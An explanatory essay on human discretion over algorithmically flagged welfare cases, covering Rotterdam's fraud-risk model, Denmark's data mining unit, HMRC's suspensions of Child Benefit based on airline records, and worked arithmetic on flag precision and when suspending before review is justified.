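# Human discretion over algorithmically flagged welfare cases: who should decide on surveillance and how long it lasts

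## What happens between a flag and an intrusive measure

Welfare agencies pay money or provide services to people who meet set conditions, such as having an income below a certain limit, a household of a certain size or an illness that rules out work. Circumstances change, people misread forms and some lie, so agencies also check whether recipients qualify. Because they cannot check everyone closely, many compare records, apply rules or run a statistical model across the whole caseload, then look more closely at the cases this flags. Some child protection services screen reports about families in a similar way.

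A flag is a mark that such a process puts on a case to single it out for attention. A risk score is a number that ranks a case by how likely some outcome is, such as an overpayment or harm to a child, and an agency turns scores into flags by choosing a cut-off. Neither burdens the person by itself. An intrusive measure is a step that burdens someone before anyone has shown wrongdoing, such as a home visit, a stopped payment or an investigator parked across the street. Surveillance is watching a person or their records over time, openly or covertly, to check entitlement or risk. Caseworkers are the officials who handle individual cases, including benefit reviewers, fraud investigators and the child protection staff who screen incoming reports.

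### From stored data to appeal

The agency collects data from the claimant, from bodies such as tax offices and employers, and from caseworkers' notes. A data match, a rule or a model turns this data into a flag or a score. A person or an automated system then selects which cases to pursue, and the agency follows up with letters, interviews or visits. Based on the findings, it may leave the benefit unchanged, correct it, stop it, reclaim past payments or add a fine. The claimant can then appeal.

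At most of these stages, the agency can have either a person or a rule decide. An automatic trigger is a rule under which a flag starts a measure before anyone has examined the case. In *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, Currie and Stewart describe a range from decision aids to systems that decide and act at once. SyRI, a Dutch system that pooled data from several agencies, was a decision aid. It flagged people as likely fraudsters, and officials could choose whether to act on the flag. Currie and Stewart place MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, at the other end of the range. It could cut off payments by itself when a claimant failed to answer a letter within ten days.

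Many flagged cases are never selected for further investigation. A national data unit in Denmark flags benefit cases, and Copenhagen selects only 13 percent of them for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The percentage does not show whether the city found the other flags weak or had too few investigators.

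Appeals give claimants limited protection against intrusive investigations. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that the US Supreme Court established in 1970 that people have a right to a hearing before the government reduces their benefits. Because that right concerns the money, a claimant who let investigators into the bedroom and then kept the full benefit usually has no decision to appeal. A hearing also cannot undo the visit.

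### What a flag can show about one person

A data match compares records from different sources and raises a flag where they disagree. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) gives an example from the Netherlands, which by the mid-2000s was looking for welfare fraud by comparing the water use at an address with the number of people who claimed to live there. A flag does not establish which record is wrong, or why. Low water use may mean that the claimant lives with a partner elsewhere, but it may also be due to a faulty meter or a long hospital stay.

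A fixed rule flags a case when it meets a condition written in advance, such as savings above the limit, so a caseworker can tell the person exactly which condition the file met. If the condition is itself a legal requirement, the flag nearly settles whether the person complies with it, provided that the data are right and no exception applies. Other rules only describe a type of person. An agency might select everyone in a certain age band with a certain living arrangement, in which case the flag shows only that the person fits that description.

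A trained model's rules come from a program that searches past cases with known outcomes for patterns that separate one outcome from the other. Its builders then apply those patterns to current cases. The resulting score reflects how often people with similar data turned out to have a problem in the past. A high score is at most a reason to look into a person's case. It contains no event, date or document that the person could dispute.

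How good a reason a flag is for an intrusive measure depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases, flagged or not, in which the suspected problem exists. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the problem exists; the other flags are false flags. A process can catch nearly every real problem and still have low precision, because when the problem is rare, there are so many cases without it that even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

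### The measures, from lightest to heaviest

| Measure | What it means for the person | Where a rule could act and where a person could |
|---|---|---|
| Checking records already held | Usually nothing noticeable | A rule can do all of it |
| Asking for documents | Finding bank statements or proof of address by a deadline | A rule can send the letter; a caseworker can judge the reply |
| Interview | An appointment, with questions about money and home life | A rule can issue the invitation; a caseworker asks the questions |
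| Home visit | Officials see the rooms, the belongings and whoever else is there | A rule can list the address; a caseworker can decide whether to go |
| Questions to third parties | Employers, landlords or neighbours learn of the inquiry | A rule can send standard requests; a caseworker can choose whom to ask |
| Payment suspension | No income from the benefit while the inquiry runs | A rule can do it at once; a caseworker can weigh the hardship first |
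| Continuing monitoring of accounts | Repeated inspection of transactions, often unnoticed | A rule can start it and keep it going; a person can set an end date |
| Covert observation | Strangers watch, and the person has no chance to explain | A rule can propose a target; people do the watching and can call it off |

The order is rough. For someone without savings, a suspended payment can do more harm in a week than a polite home visit. Requests for documents are routine in many systems, including the British Targeted Case Review of Universal Credit claims, but a person who cannot find the papers may lose money. Even the measures in the top row are not always harmless. Well and colleagues found that ALLEGRO, the software behind Germany's basic unemployment benefit, leaves caseworkers broad discretion and makes no risk assessments from historic data. They found that it still increases surveillance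 because the agency shares claimants' data with outside bodies.

Home visits are much older than the software. Gilman lists searches of recipients' homes, intrusive questioning, drug tests and fingerprinting among the established ways of policing American welfare. In Rotterdam, fraud controllers went through one mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by WIRED and the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

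Heavier measures do not always need more staff. Home visits do need staff, and the cost limits how many an agency can make. Suspending payments and monitoring accounts are near the bottom of the table, and software can do either to ten thousand people about as easily as to one.

### Rotterdam's former model

Rotterdam used a trained model to pick welfare recipients for re-examination until 2021. Few similar systems are as well documented, because the city gave journalists the code, the list of inputs and finally the model itself. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, deployed in 2017, and the city took over development the next year.

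According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the model ran 315 inputs for each of about 30,000 recipients through 500 decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and counted the top tenth as high risk. On average, the city selected about 1,000 people a year.

Human judgement entered this process well before a case was flagged. According to Pulitzer Center, 54 of the 315 inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments, some of them about a person's appearance. The system also recorded the free comment field as 1 if a caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so a note praising someone's drive had the same effect as one complaining that they lacked it. The caseworkers' manual contained no warning that their notes fed a risk score. The journalists tested the effect of such impressions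 by changing a hypothetical man's attributes one after another. When they entered a caseworker's doubt that he would find work in the city, he moved 3,290 places closer to investigation.

The outcomes that the model learned from also depended on human judgment. The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, and investigators had found half of them in breach of the rules. That share does not represent Rotterdam's welfare recipients as a whole, because some of these people came to the city's notice through anonymous tips or through checks on whole categories, such as all men in one postcode. The label also did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. The data included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of the caseload, yet youth raised scores more than any other attribute in the journalists' tests.

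Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the municipality's own privacy assessment, reports that from 2018 to 2021 the model led to more stopped benefits and reclaimed payments per investigation than random selection did. Lighthouse Reports found internal documents that put the advantage at 50 percent, and quotes the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who read the city's performance curve as "essentially random guessing". Mitchell's phrase seems too strong if the 50 percent figure is right. But a model can outperform random selection and still be wrong about many of the people it selects. Stopped or reclaimed benefits are also evidence of error, which may not be fraud.

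The model only ranked people. Staff carried out every re-examination in the same way, without knowing whether the model or a random draw had selected the person. This was a good protection against deference, which means following a score against one's own reading of the case, because the interviewer never saw the score. But the protection did not extend to selection. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, Gemeente Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, explains that the city passed over some high scorers, such as those it had recently examined. Otherwise a high enough score led to an invitation, so the score was very close to an automatic trigger for an interview.

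Sources disagree about how intrusive that measure was. In a letter to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city's executive insisted that a re-examination is a periodic conversation and that a fraud investigation starts only after a concrete signal or report. Lighthouse Reports says some referrals led to home visits. Both accounts can be true if an interview sometimes produced the signal. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent commission's advice on the Rotterdam case, accepts that the procedure is formally not a fraud investigation, but adds that people find it stressful and that an invitation can feel like an accusation. The commission also considered the model too complex to explain to the people it selected, which made it practically impossible for them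 to object. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, had already warned that people could not see what part the algorithm played in their invitation.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and went back to drawing names at random while it worked on a successor that would learn only from randomly selected cases. It paused that work in 2023. According to the register entry, the city concluded that it cannot currently develop an algorithm that fits its policy. In October 2024 it began introducing team discussions of cases for caseworkers. It also now has a "four eyes" rule, which requires a second official for reclaims of €2,500 or more and for those with a large impact on the person.

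### Who holds the discretion

Discretion is an official's legal and practical freedom to choose between courses of action on the facts of a case. In the classic account, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers and welfare workers "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that they make policy as well as carry it out. Their rules are too general to settle each case and their caseloads are too large for full attention, so they develop routines and apply the rules more strictly in some cases than in others. Together, these choices make up the policy that the public experiences. Discretion can be good when it lets a caseworker excuse a claimant who missed a deadline because of a funeral, but it can also be arbitrary, since another caseworker might not do the same.

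Zajko notes that later scholars added two stages to Lipsky's account. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through software that structures what they ask and record. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases largely without a caseworker. Well and colleagues describe how the caseworker's discretion then passes to the engineers, who choose the type of model, the data and the weight of each factor. They cite a project in New York City's children's services where staff preferred a more accurate model to one whose results they could understand, which limited what anyone could later say about a particular family's score.

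A designer exercises discretion over thousands of people at once, before meeting any of them, and so, unlike a caseworker, cannot make an exception for a funeral. In Rotterdam, people chose to count mistakes as fraud, code every comment as a 1 and set the cutoff at the top tenth. The city agreed the yearly number of re-examinations with its council, and a caseworker conducted each interview. An override, meaning a decision that departs from the score or flag, needs someone in a position to make it, but between those two steps hardly anyone had to decide whether a particular person should be called in.

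An agency that uses flags has to settle which measures, if any, a flag may start on its own, who decides on surveillance, and who decides when it stops. Even if its rules require a person to decide whether a flag leads to a measure, that decision may not amount to meaningful human review. Lawyers and researchers use that term for review by someone with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome.

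## Arguments for and against acting on a flag alone

An agency that suspends a benefit as soon as a flag appears, and checks the claim afterwards, saves public money if the claim was wrong. But if the claim was correct, a household that met every condition goes without that income until someone looks at the file. Whether automatic suspension is defensible depends heavily on how often each outcome occurs.

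### How often a flag is right

The precision of a set of flags depends on the base rate, on the detection rate (the share of wrong claims that the process flags) and on the false-flag rate (the share of correct claims that it flags):

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)

In an invented caseload of 10,000 claims, 300 are wrong. A process that detects 70 percent of the wrong claims and flags 5 percent of the correct ones would flag 210 wrong claims and 485 correct ones. Its precision would be 30 percent, meaning that about seven in ten of the people it flags are entitled to what they receive, even though it leaves 95 percent of correct claims unflagged.

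Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The same hypothetical process would have a precision of 61 percent if 10 percent of claims were wrong, but only 12 percent if 1 percent were wrong. It is therefore risky to judge a model by its results on people whom investigators already suspected. Half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken the rules, and the process would reach 93 percent precision in a group like that.

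Flags can be useful even when their precision is low. An inspector who picked claims at random would need to check about 7,000 to find 210 wrong ones, while an inspector who followed the flags would need to check 695. This difference supports using flags to decide where to look, but it gives much less support to treating a flag as a finding that a claim is wrong.

### What a flag shows about one person

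Many lawyers and philosophers would object to penalising someone on a model's output alone, even if a better model's flags were correct 99 percent of the time. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, traces the objection to the intuition that showing something is "true of many people just like you" is different from showing that it is true of you. A standard illustration is a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and no evidence shows which one did not. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, but convicting one on that figure alone still seems wrong because the court has no evidence of what he himself did.

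A risk score is based on the behaviour of other people, as Jorgensen points out in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. Making the model fairer does not remove this problem. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an ideal of individual justice, under which officials assess each person case by case. Even a model that treats similar people similarly can violate this ideal, because it still generalises across everyone with the same recorded features and will fail a claimant whose case is unusual in a way that nobody recorded.

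Chiao does not think the intuition settles the matter. Eyewitness testimony also depends on generalisations about how well people see and remember. A judge who refuses bail after noting a man's age, demeanour and lack of steady work is generalising too, but has never tested those generalisations, as the designers of a validated risk tool have. Courts also accept DNA evidence, which relies on estimates of how common a genetic profile is. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, argue that some probabilities computed by software are more than bare statistics and can meet a court's standard of proof. In welfare, a payroll record of a claimant's wages in March seems more likely to meet such a standard than a score built from age and postcode, though the record may be wrong.

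Chiao also distinguishes questions about probability from questions about what happened. Statistics are relevant to a bail hearing because it is meant to establish how likely someone is to flee. Choosing whose file to check is also a question about probability, whereas whether a claimant hid a partner in March is a question about what happened. Suspensions are hard to classify on this view. Officials can call them provisional, but for a family without savings, a suspension has much the same effect as a verdict until someone lifts it.

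Chiao discusses a practical objection from the legal scholars Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, who argue that statistical verdicts weaken the incentive to obey the law because people in the suspect group will face liability whatever they do. For example, if a claimant's age and household type are enough to stop the benefit, the claimant gains little by reporting a change of income promptly. Chiao replies that people also obey the law for moral and social reasons, so the effect probably varies a good deal.

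Jorgensen would also allow some prediction. She interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the burdens of law enforcement. In her view, authorities may use a characteristic as a predictor only if people can control it, they can know that it counts, and any unavoidable burden brings a greater benefit to the people who bear it. Rotterdam's model would fail at least the first condition, since it scored people higher for being young. Jorgensen wrote about criminal law, and one could answer that people who apply for welfare accept some checking in return. That seems fair for checks that everyone faces but less convincing for extra checks that fall on the young.

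### Reasons to act at once

Waiting to act on a flag costs money, and can cost a great deal when the fraud is organised. Gilman, a critic of fraud algorithms, cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, 11 to 15 percent of the total paid out. Criminal groups used stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states at once. Caseworkers who read files one at a time cannot keep up with thousands of claims, and the money may be impossible to recover once it is paid.

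Delay also hurts honest claimants, because someone who has misread a form builds up a larger debt every week the mistake goes unnoticed. Denmark's benefits agency gives this as a reason for wanting its algorithms to check people when they first apply, according to the Pulitzer Center.

A rule also treats like cases alike, which Binns traces back to Aristotle's account of justice. A trained model gives the same output for the same input until someone replaces it, whereas two caseworkers may read the same file differently, and one caseworker may read it differently at different times. Caseworkers also bring prejudices, and in Rotterdam they supplied the inputs about people's appearance. An agency can test a model for bias on the whole caseload in a day, which it can rarely do with its staff.

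But treating like cases alike requires knowing which cases are alike. Zimmermann argues in *Proceed with Caution* that where society is already unjust, algorithmic systems on their own can't distinguish finely enough which similarities matter, and that people have to deliberate to work this out. For example, two claimants who missed the same deadline can have identical records even if one was in hospital and the other forgot. Binns (2022) also argues, in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, but he warns that agencies may apply that judgement unevenly. If reviewers read some files closely and leave the rest to the software, only some people get individual treatment, which creates a new inequality.

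Finally, reviewing the 695 flags in the invented caseload at £40 each would cost £27,800, which the agency could otherwise spend on deciding new claims faster.

### The Danish defence

Denmark's agency says that it does not act on flags alone. Annika Jacobsen, who heads its data mining unit, told journalists that the algorithms never cancel a benefit. They mark people as suspicious, a human investigator makes the final decision, and the person can appeal. "There will always be a person that looks into your data," she said. She also defends flags as better than anonymous tips, which she considers unreliable, and random checks, which she considers unfair because they burden people against whom there are no grounds for suspicion.

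This is a good answer to the charge that a machine punishes people, but not to the objection that an investigation is itself a burden. Of the nearly 50,000 cases the unit selected in 2022, about 4,000, or 8 percent, ended in some form of punishment. Local investigators choose which cases to pursue, so some of the other 46,000 people may never have been contacted, but those who were had to go through an inquiry. In a case the broadcaster DR documented in 2019, a recipient said that investigators had searched her social media for signs of a relationship before wrongly accusing her of fraud. People under investigation in Denmark told Amnesty International that it felt like "sitting at the end of a gun". Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) also covers the monitoring of people who have claimed nothing themselves but are connected to recipients.

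Some critics object to the data collection that precedes any flag. The Danish think tank Justitia calls the agency's collection "systematic surveillance", which would make it a wrong done to everyone in the database, flagged or not. Jacobsen doubts that a person suffers any violation merely because a machine has processed their data. The two sides are talking about different harms, and a human decision after the flag remedies neither the data collection nor the stress of the inquiry.

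How much the human decision helps depends on when it comes. Morten Bruun Jonassen, a former police officer, leads the Copenhagen team that checks addresses and benefits. He starts more investigations from tips by schools and social workers than from flags, which account for 13 percent of his team's cases, half the national average. (Lighthouse Reports instead gives 13 percent as the share of flags that Copenhagen pursues.) Staff in an office like his can spare people an investigation by rejecting weak flags before contacting anyone, but rejecting them after the interview spares people only the penalty.

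A human decision also gives the claimant someone to hold accountable. With an automatic trigger, the programmer wrote the rule, a manager set the cut-off and a vendor may own the model, so each can blame the others. Gilman adds that vendors plead trade secrecy and that agencies do not always understand the systems they buy. A named investigator can at least explain the decision and reverse it. But a person's signature on a decision is weak evidence that they made it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that European law has embraced such a right but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

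Denmark is debating a draft law that would make it easier for public bodies to use AI on citizens' data and as support in casework. An expert quoted in Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) called the draft dangerous and an invitation to unlawful practice, and critics say its requirements for keeping humans in control are too vague. Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reports that Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, vice-chair of the Danish social workers' union, has also warned about AI in municipal casework. If the law doesn't define the reviewer's task, the Danish defence is much weaker.

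### When acting at once pays

Much of this dispute comes down to three quantities. Let p be the precision of the flags, H the harm that a measure does to an entitled person, and L the loss that it prevents when the flag is right. An agency that acts on every flag saves p × L per flag on average and does (1 − p) × H of harm. The saving is larger only if

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose a suspension costs an entitled claimant £500 in late fees, borrowing and missed meals, and suspending a wrong claim prevents a loss of £800, or eight weeks of overpayment at £100 a week. Suspending on a flag alone then breaks even when 38 percent of flags are correct, but only 30 percent are. Over all 695 flags, the agency saves £168,000 and does £242,500 of harm. To break even with the same detection rate, it would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5 percent to just under 3.5 percent.

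L should include only what the agency saves by acting now instead of after a check, so L is smaller if the agency can reclaim the overpayment later. H does not shrink in this way for a tenant who has already lost the flat.

The philosophical debate offers some support for a threshold that depends on the stakes. The same philosopher, writing as Bolinger, suggests in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* that the evidence needed to treat a claim as true plausibly depends on how much harm an error would do. If so, the same score can justify one measure but not another. A letter asking for a payslip might cause an entitled person £20 worth of lost time and worry. If the reply would let the agency prevent the same £800 loss, the threshold is 2.4 percent, and almost any flag would justify the letter. If a suspension leads to an eviction that costs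 the family £5,000, the threshold is 86 percent.

This arithmetic underlies proportionality, the principle that a measure should burden people no more than its purpose requires. It favours taking lighter steps first, which also improves the evidence for heavier ones. Suppose 60 percent of the falsely flagged claimants clear themselves by answering a letter with a payslip, and nobody with a wrong claim does. That leaves 194 false flags and 210 right ones, so precision rises to 52 percent, which is enough to justify a suspension on the earlier figures. But the letter itself must impose little burden. If the benefit stops when nobody replies within ten days, as could happen under Michigan's system, the letter does as much harm as a suspension to anyone who misses the deadline because they are ill or have moved.

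Under the same rule, an automatic trigger is easiest to defend for a batch of new claims in invented names. H is close to zero and L is large, so an agency should hold the payments at once. Stolen identities are a harder case, because the real owner may need the benefit next month. H is much higher than in either case for an established recipient who depends on the money for rent.

Denmark's data mining unit recovered €23.1 million on an annual budget of €3.1 million. If those recoveries came from the 4,000 cases that ended in punishment, they amount to about €500 for each of the other 46,000 people selected. Roughly, then, selection and investigation together do more good than harm only if the average harm to those people is below €500, or somewhat less after subtracting staff costs. A quick look at someone's records surely does less harm than that, but months of inquiry followed by a false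 accusation may well do more.

### What a review is worth

A caseworker could instead review each flag before the suspension starts, at a cost of £40 per review. The reviewer clears 60 percent of the false flags but also wrongly clears 10 percent of the correct ones. Per flag, the review avoids about £209 of harm (70 percent × 60 percent × £500, before rounding) and costs about £64, made up of the £40 fee and £24 of losses that the agency would otherwise have prevented. The agency is therefore £145 better off per flag than if it acted at once.

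If reviewers clear only 5 percent of the false flags, the gain falls to about £17 per flag. That does not cover even the fee. The totals for the invented caseload look like this:

| What the agency does with 695 flags | Wrong claims suspended | Correct claims suspended | Savings minus harm and review costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores them | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Suspends at once | 210 | 485 | −£74,500 |
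| Reviews first, clearing 60% of false flags | 189 | 194 | +£26,400 |
| Reviews first, clearing 5% of false flags | 189 | 461 | about −£107,000 |

On these figures, review does better than immediate suspension once reviewers clear about 18 percent of the false flags, but they have to clear about half before it does better than ignoring the flags and suspending nobody. Between those two rates, a manager could truthfully report that review had improved the system even though the system still did more harm than good. The value of review therefore depends on how often caseworkers clear false flags, and an agency that relies on review as its safeguard should know that rate.

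The sum uses an average H, although the harm is concentrated on people with no savings. It treats errors as separate events, although one faulty data feed can stop thousands of payments in a week, as when Britain suspended child benefit based on travel records. It also leaves out lasting harms. Gilman reports that false accusations in Michigan broke up marriages and damaged credit records, which then led people to lose homes and jobs. Nor does the sum include harm to people who were never flagged, such as children in the household or eligible families who are now afraid to apply. It omits possible benefits of acting on a flag too, including any deterrence of fraud and the public's confidence that the money goes where it should.

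Jorgensen's argument also gives a reason to object to the sum itself, which sets harm to one person against savings for everyone else. She holds that the authorities must be able to justify a procedure to each person subject to it, and a good average doesn't provide that justification. On that view, the threshold is a minimum, because a trigger that passes it may still be unfair to the people it affects. A trigger that fails it does more harm than good even by the agency's own accounting.

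### What the public and claimants prefer

The case for acting on a flag alone depends on how one weighs speed against error. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, *Nature Communications*, 2025) examined how 3,249 people weigh them in three experiments. In the first, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, rated whether a public servant or an AI program should handle an application, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was one to six weeks faster than the usual eight-week wait, but it wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more people. In the second, 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them on Universal Credit, made similar ratings with a usual wait of four weeks. In the third, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs.

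On average, the American respondents in the first experiment accepted a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved, and the British respondents accepted 5 points. A week is an eighth of the American wait and a quarter of the British one, so both groups accepted a loss of roughly 0.2 points for each percent of the wait saved. The third experiment found the same rate.

Claimants were more reluctant, with ratings on average 5.9 points lower than other people's in the first experiment and 5.7 points lower in the second. The gap is modest on a 100-point scale, but it appeared in both countries. In the third experiment, claimants cared nearly as much as others about wrongful rejections but gave speed only about half as much weight as others did. This somewhat weakens the argument that automation helps claimants by reducing delays.

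People who do not claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide, by 6.4 points in the first experiment and by 4.2 points in Britain, even though researchers there paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. A government that consults the general public will therefore tend to hear more enthusiasm for automation than claimants feel, even from people who sincerely try to speak for them.

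Respondents leaned slightly towards humans even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, with a British average of 45.4, where 50 would be neutral. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* reports the same tendency, but attributes it to a subset of respondents who expect humans to do better in the real world. A comparable group prefers algorithms. Opinion on algorithmic government is similarly split. Magistro found that 55.6 percent of 17,000 respondents in 16 wealthy countries supported most of the reasons for it.

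Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, showed 1,213 American adults five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme, and asked whether each proposal was acceptable, fair and efficient. They varied nine features at random to isolate the effect of each. An explanation of the decision, notice to the person, the option of a hearing and human involvement each made proposals more acceptable. Accuracy mattered most for whether people thought a proposal efficient. These preferences fit the complaints of arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity that Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, heard from participants in three experiments.

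Support for human involvement has limits. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked British residents about visas and parking permits in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but respondents wanted less of it when parking officials had wide discretion, perhaps because they feared the official's whims more than the software's errors. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two German studies of policing and health care, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people gave up transparency and involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness.

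Horvath and colleagues found that an appeals system raised acceptance. But when Dong and colleagues told some British respondents that rejected claimants could appeal to a public servant, those respondents believed it and were still no more willing to let the AI decide. That experiment concerned new applications, where a mistake means that payments don't start. An appeal is probably even less reassuring to someone already living on the benefit, because the rent is due before anyone hears the appeal.

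## Cases where agencies acted before anyone checked

Agencies seldom publish enough figures to show how often immediate suspensions affect the wrong people, but British Child Benefit is an exception. In 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped payments to 23,794 families because travel records suggested they had left the country. The National Audit Office, the state's auditor, then investigated, and its *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the fullest account.

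### Child Benefit and the airline records

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants must live in the UK, with some exceptions, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC had no reliable way to detect families who moved abroad and kept claiming, and it originally estimated that these claims cost £10 million to £30 million a year.

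The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds the passenger details that airlines submit before departure. It agreed to compare them with HMRC's list of claimants and return the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. These records show who intended to fly, including people who cancelled at the last minute. The comparison also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived.

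HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and experienced compliance staff looked up the matched claimants in payroll records. If someone had still been working for a British employer during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. This check removed 12 percent of the matches. It took some judgement, since a payroll entry can also reflect a pension or a job with an international firm.

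After a few smaller exclusions, HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claims. It immediately stopped each payment and asked the family to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61 percent of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took the higher rate as support for suspending payments before checking. The other 1,411 families had lost payments they were entitled to.

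HMRC had planned to staff the wider rollout with people who had worked on tax credits and knew compliance work. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the enquiry. They also gave people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a longer form, with 73 questions instead of the pilot's 14. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of either change. The Home Office also accidentally searched the previous five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC did not notice until the rollout had begun.

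HMRC opened a few hundred new enquiries a week when the rollout started in August 2025, and 5,240 a week by October. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people could fly out and return through Ireland, across a land border where the data doesn't record crossings. By mid-October, claimants were phoning in large numbers and members of parliament were complaining. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

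HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff followed guidance and suspended the payments manually. That may be accurate, but it made little difference to the families. Staff had excluded a few groups, such as people already under enquiry. Otherwise, nobody had looked for evidence that the match was wrong before the payments stopped, so the suspensions were in effect automatic.

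### How often the travel data were right

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
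| Ineligible, as a share of cases left after the payroll check | 61% | 49% |

The 23-point gap between the pilot's 61 percent and the rollout's 38 percent overstates how much worse the rollout did, because the two figures have different denominators. The pilot's figure is a share of the enquiries opened, after the payroll check had already removed many entitled people. The rollout's figure is a share of all the matches that HMRC investigated, including the 5,327 people whom the late payroll check cleared. The gap is 16 points if the payroll removals are counted in both figures (54 against 38 percent) and 12 points if they are left out of both (61 against 49 percent).

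Moving the payroll check cannot explain the remaining gap by itself, because each of these comparisons treats the check the same way whenever it took place. HMRC attributes the gap to its checks becoming easier to pass. From late October it let families confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and the simplified payroll check also tended to favour the claimant. The National Audit Office thinks it likely that the telephone option lowered the standard of evidence. If easier checks explain the whole gap, some of the families HMRC cleared really had left, and the travel data were more accurate than the 38 percent figure suggests.

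The five-year window suggests instead that the flags themselves had got worse. A mother who spent four months abroad in 2021 and has lived in Leeds ever since is a much weaker suspect than one who flew out last spring and has no return flight. The longer window also made the match more likely to flag claims for children born after the absence.

The effects of easier evidence and the longer window can't be separated using the published figures. But for easier evidence to account for the whole gap, HMRC would have had to clear between 3,100 and 3,800 ineligible families, or at least one in five of all those it cleared. That seems a lot, so the longer window probably mattered too.

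The label "confirmed ineligible" is also less certain than it sounds, because HMRC ended the claims of people who did not reply, whatever the reason. According to The Detail, claimants later appealed and overturned about 14 percent of the pilot's ineligibility findings. Of the 628 rollout cases still open, HMRC had first judged 507 ineligible, then reopened them when the claimants asked it to reconsider.

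### What suspending first cost

The National Audit Office's press notice put the number of eligible claimants who lost their payments at "over 8000". That figure leaves out the people whom the payroll check cleared after their payments had stopped. Including them, the total is 14,156, or 59 percent of everyone suspended.

Keeping the payroll check at the start would have spared about 3,000 of these families at the pilot's removal rate, or 5,327 at the rollout's higher rate. At least 8,829 others would still have lost their payments, because HMRC suspended payments before asking questions.

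Asking families first would have cost little. A month of Child Benefit for two children is about £195. If the 9,010 ineligible families had two children on average, giving all of them a month's notice would have cost about £1.8 million, some of which HMRC could have tried to reclaim. HMRC estimates the rollout's gross savings at £60 million, nearly all from ending wrong claims, which it could have done just as well a month later. With a month's payment at stake and 38 percent of flags correct, immediate suspension would pass the precision threshold only if it did less than about £120 of harm to an entitled family.

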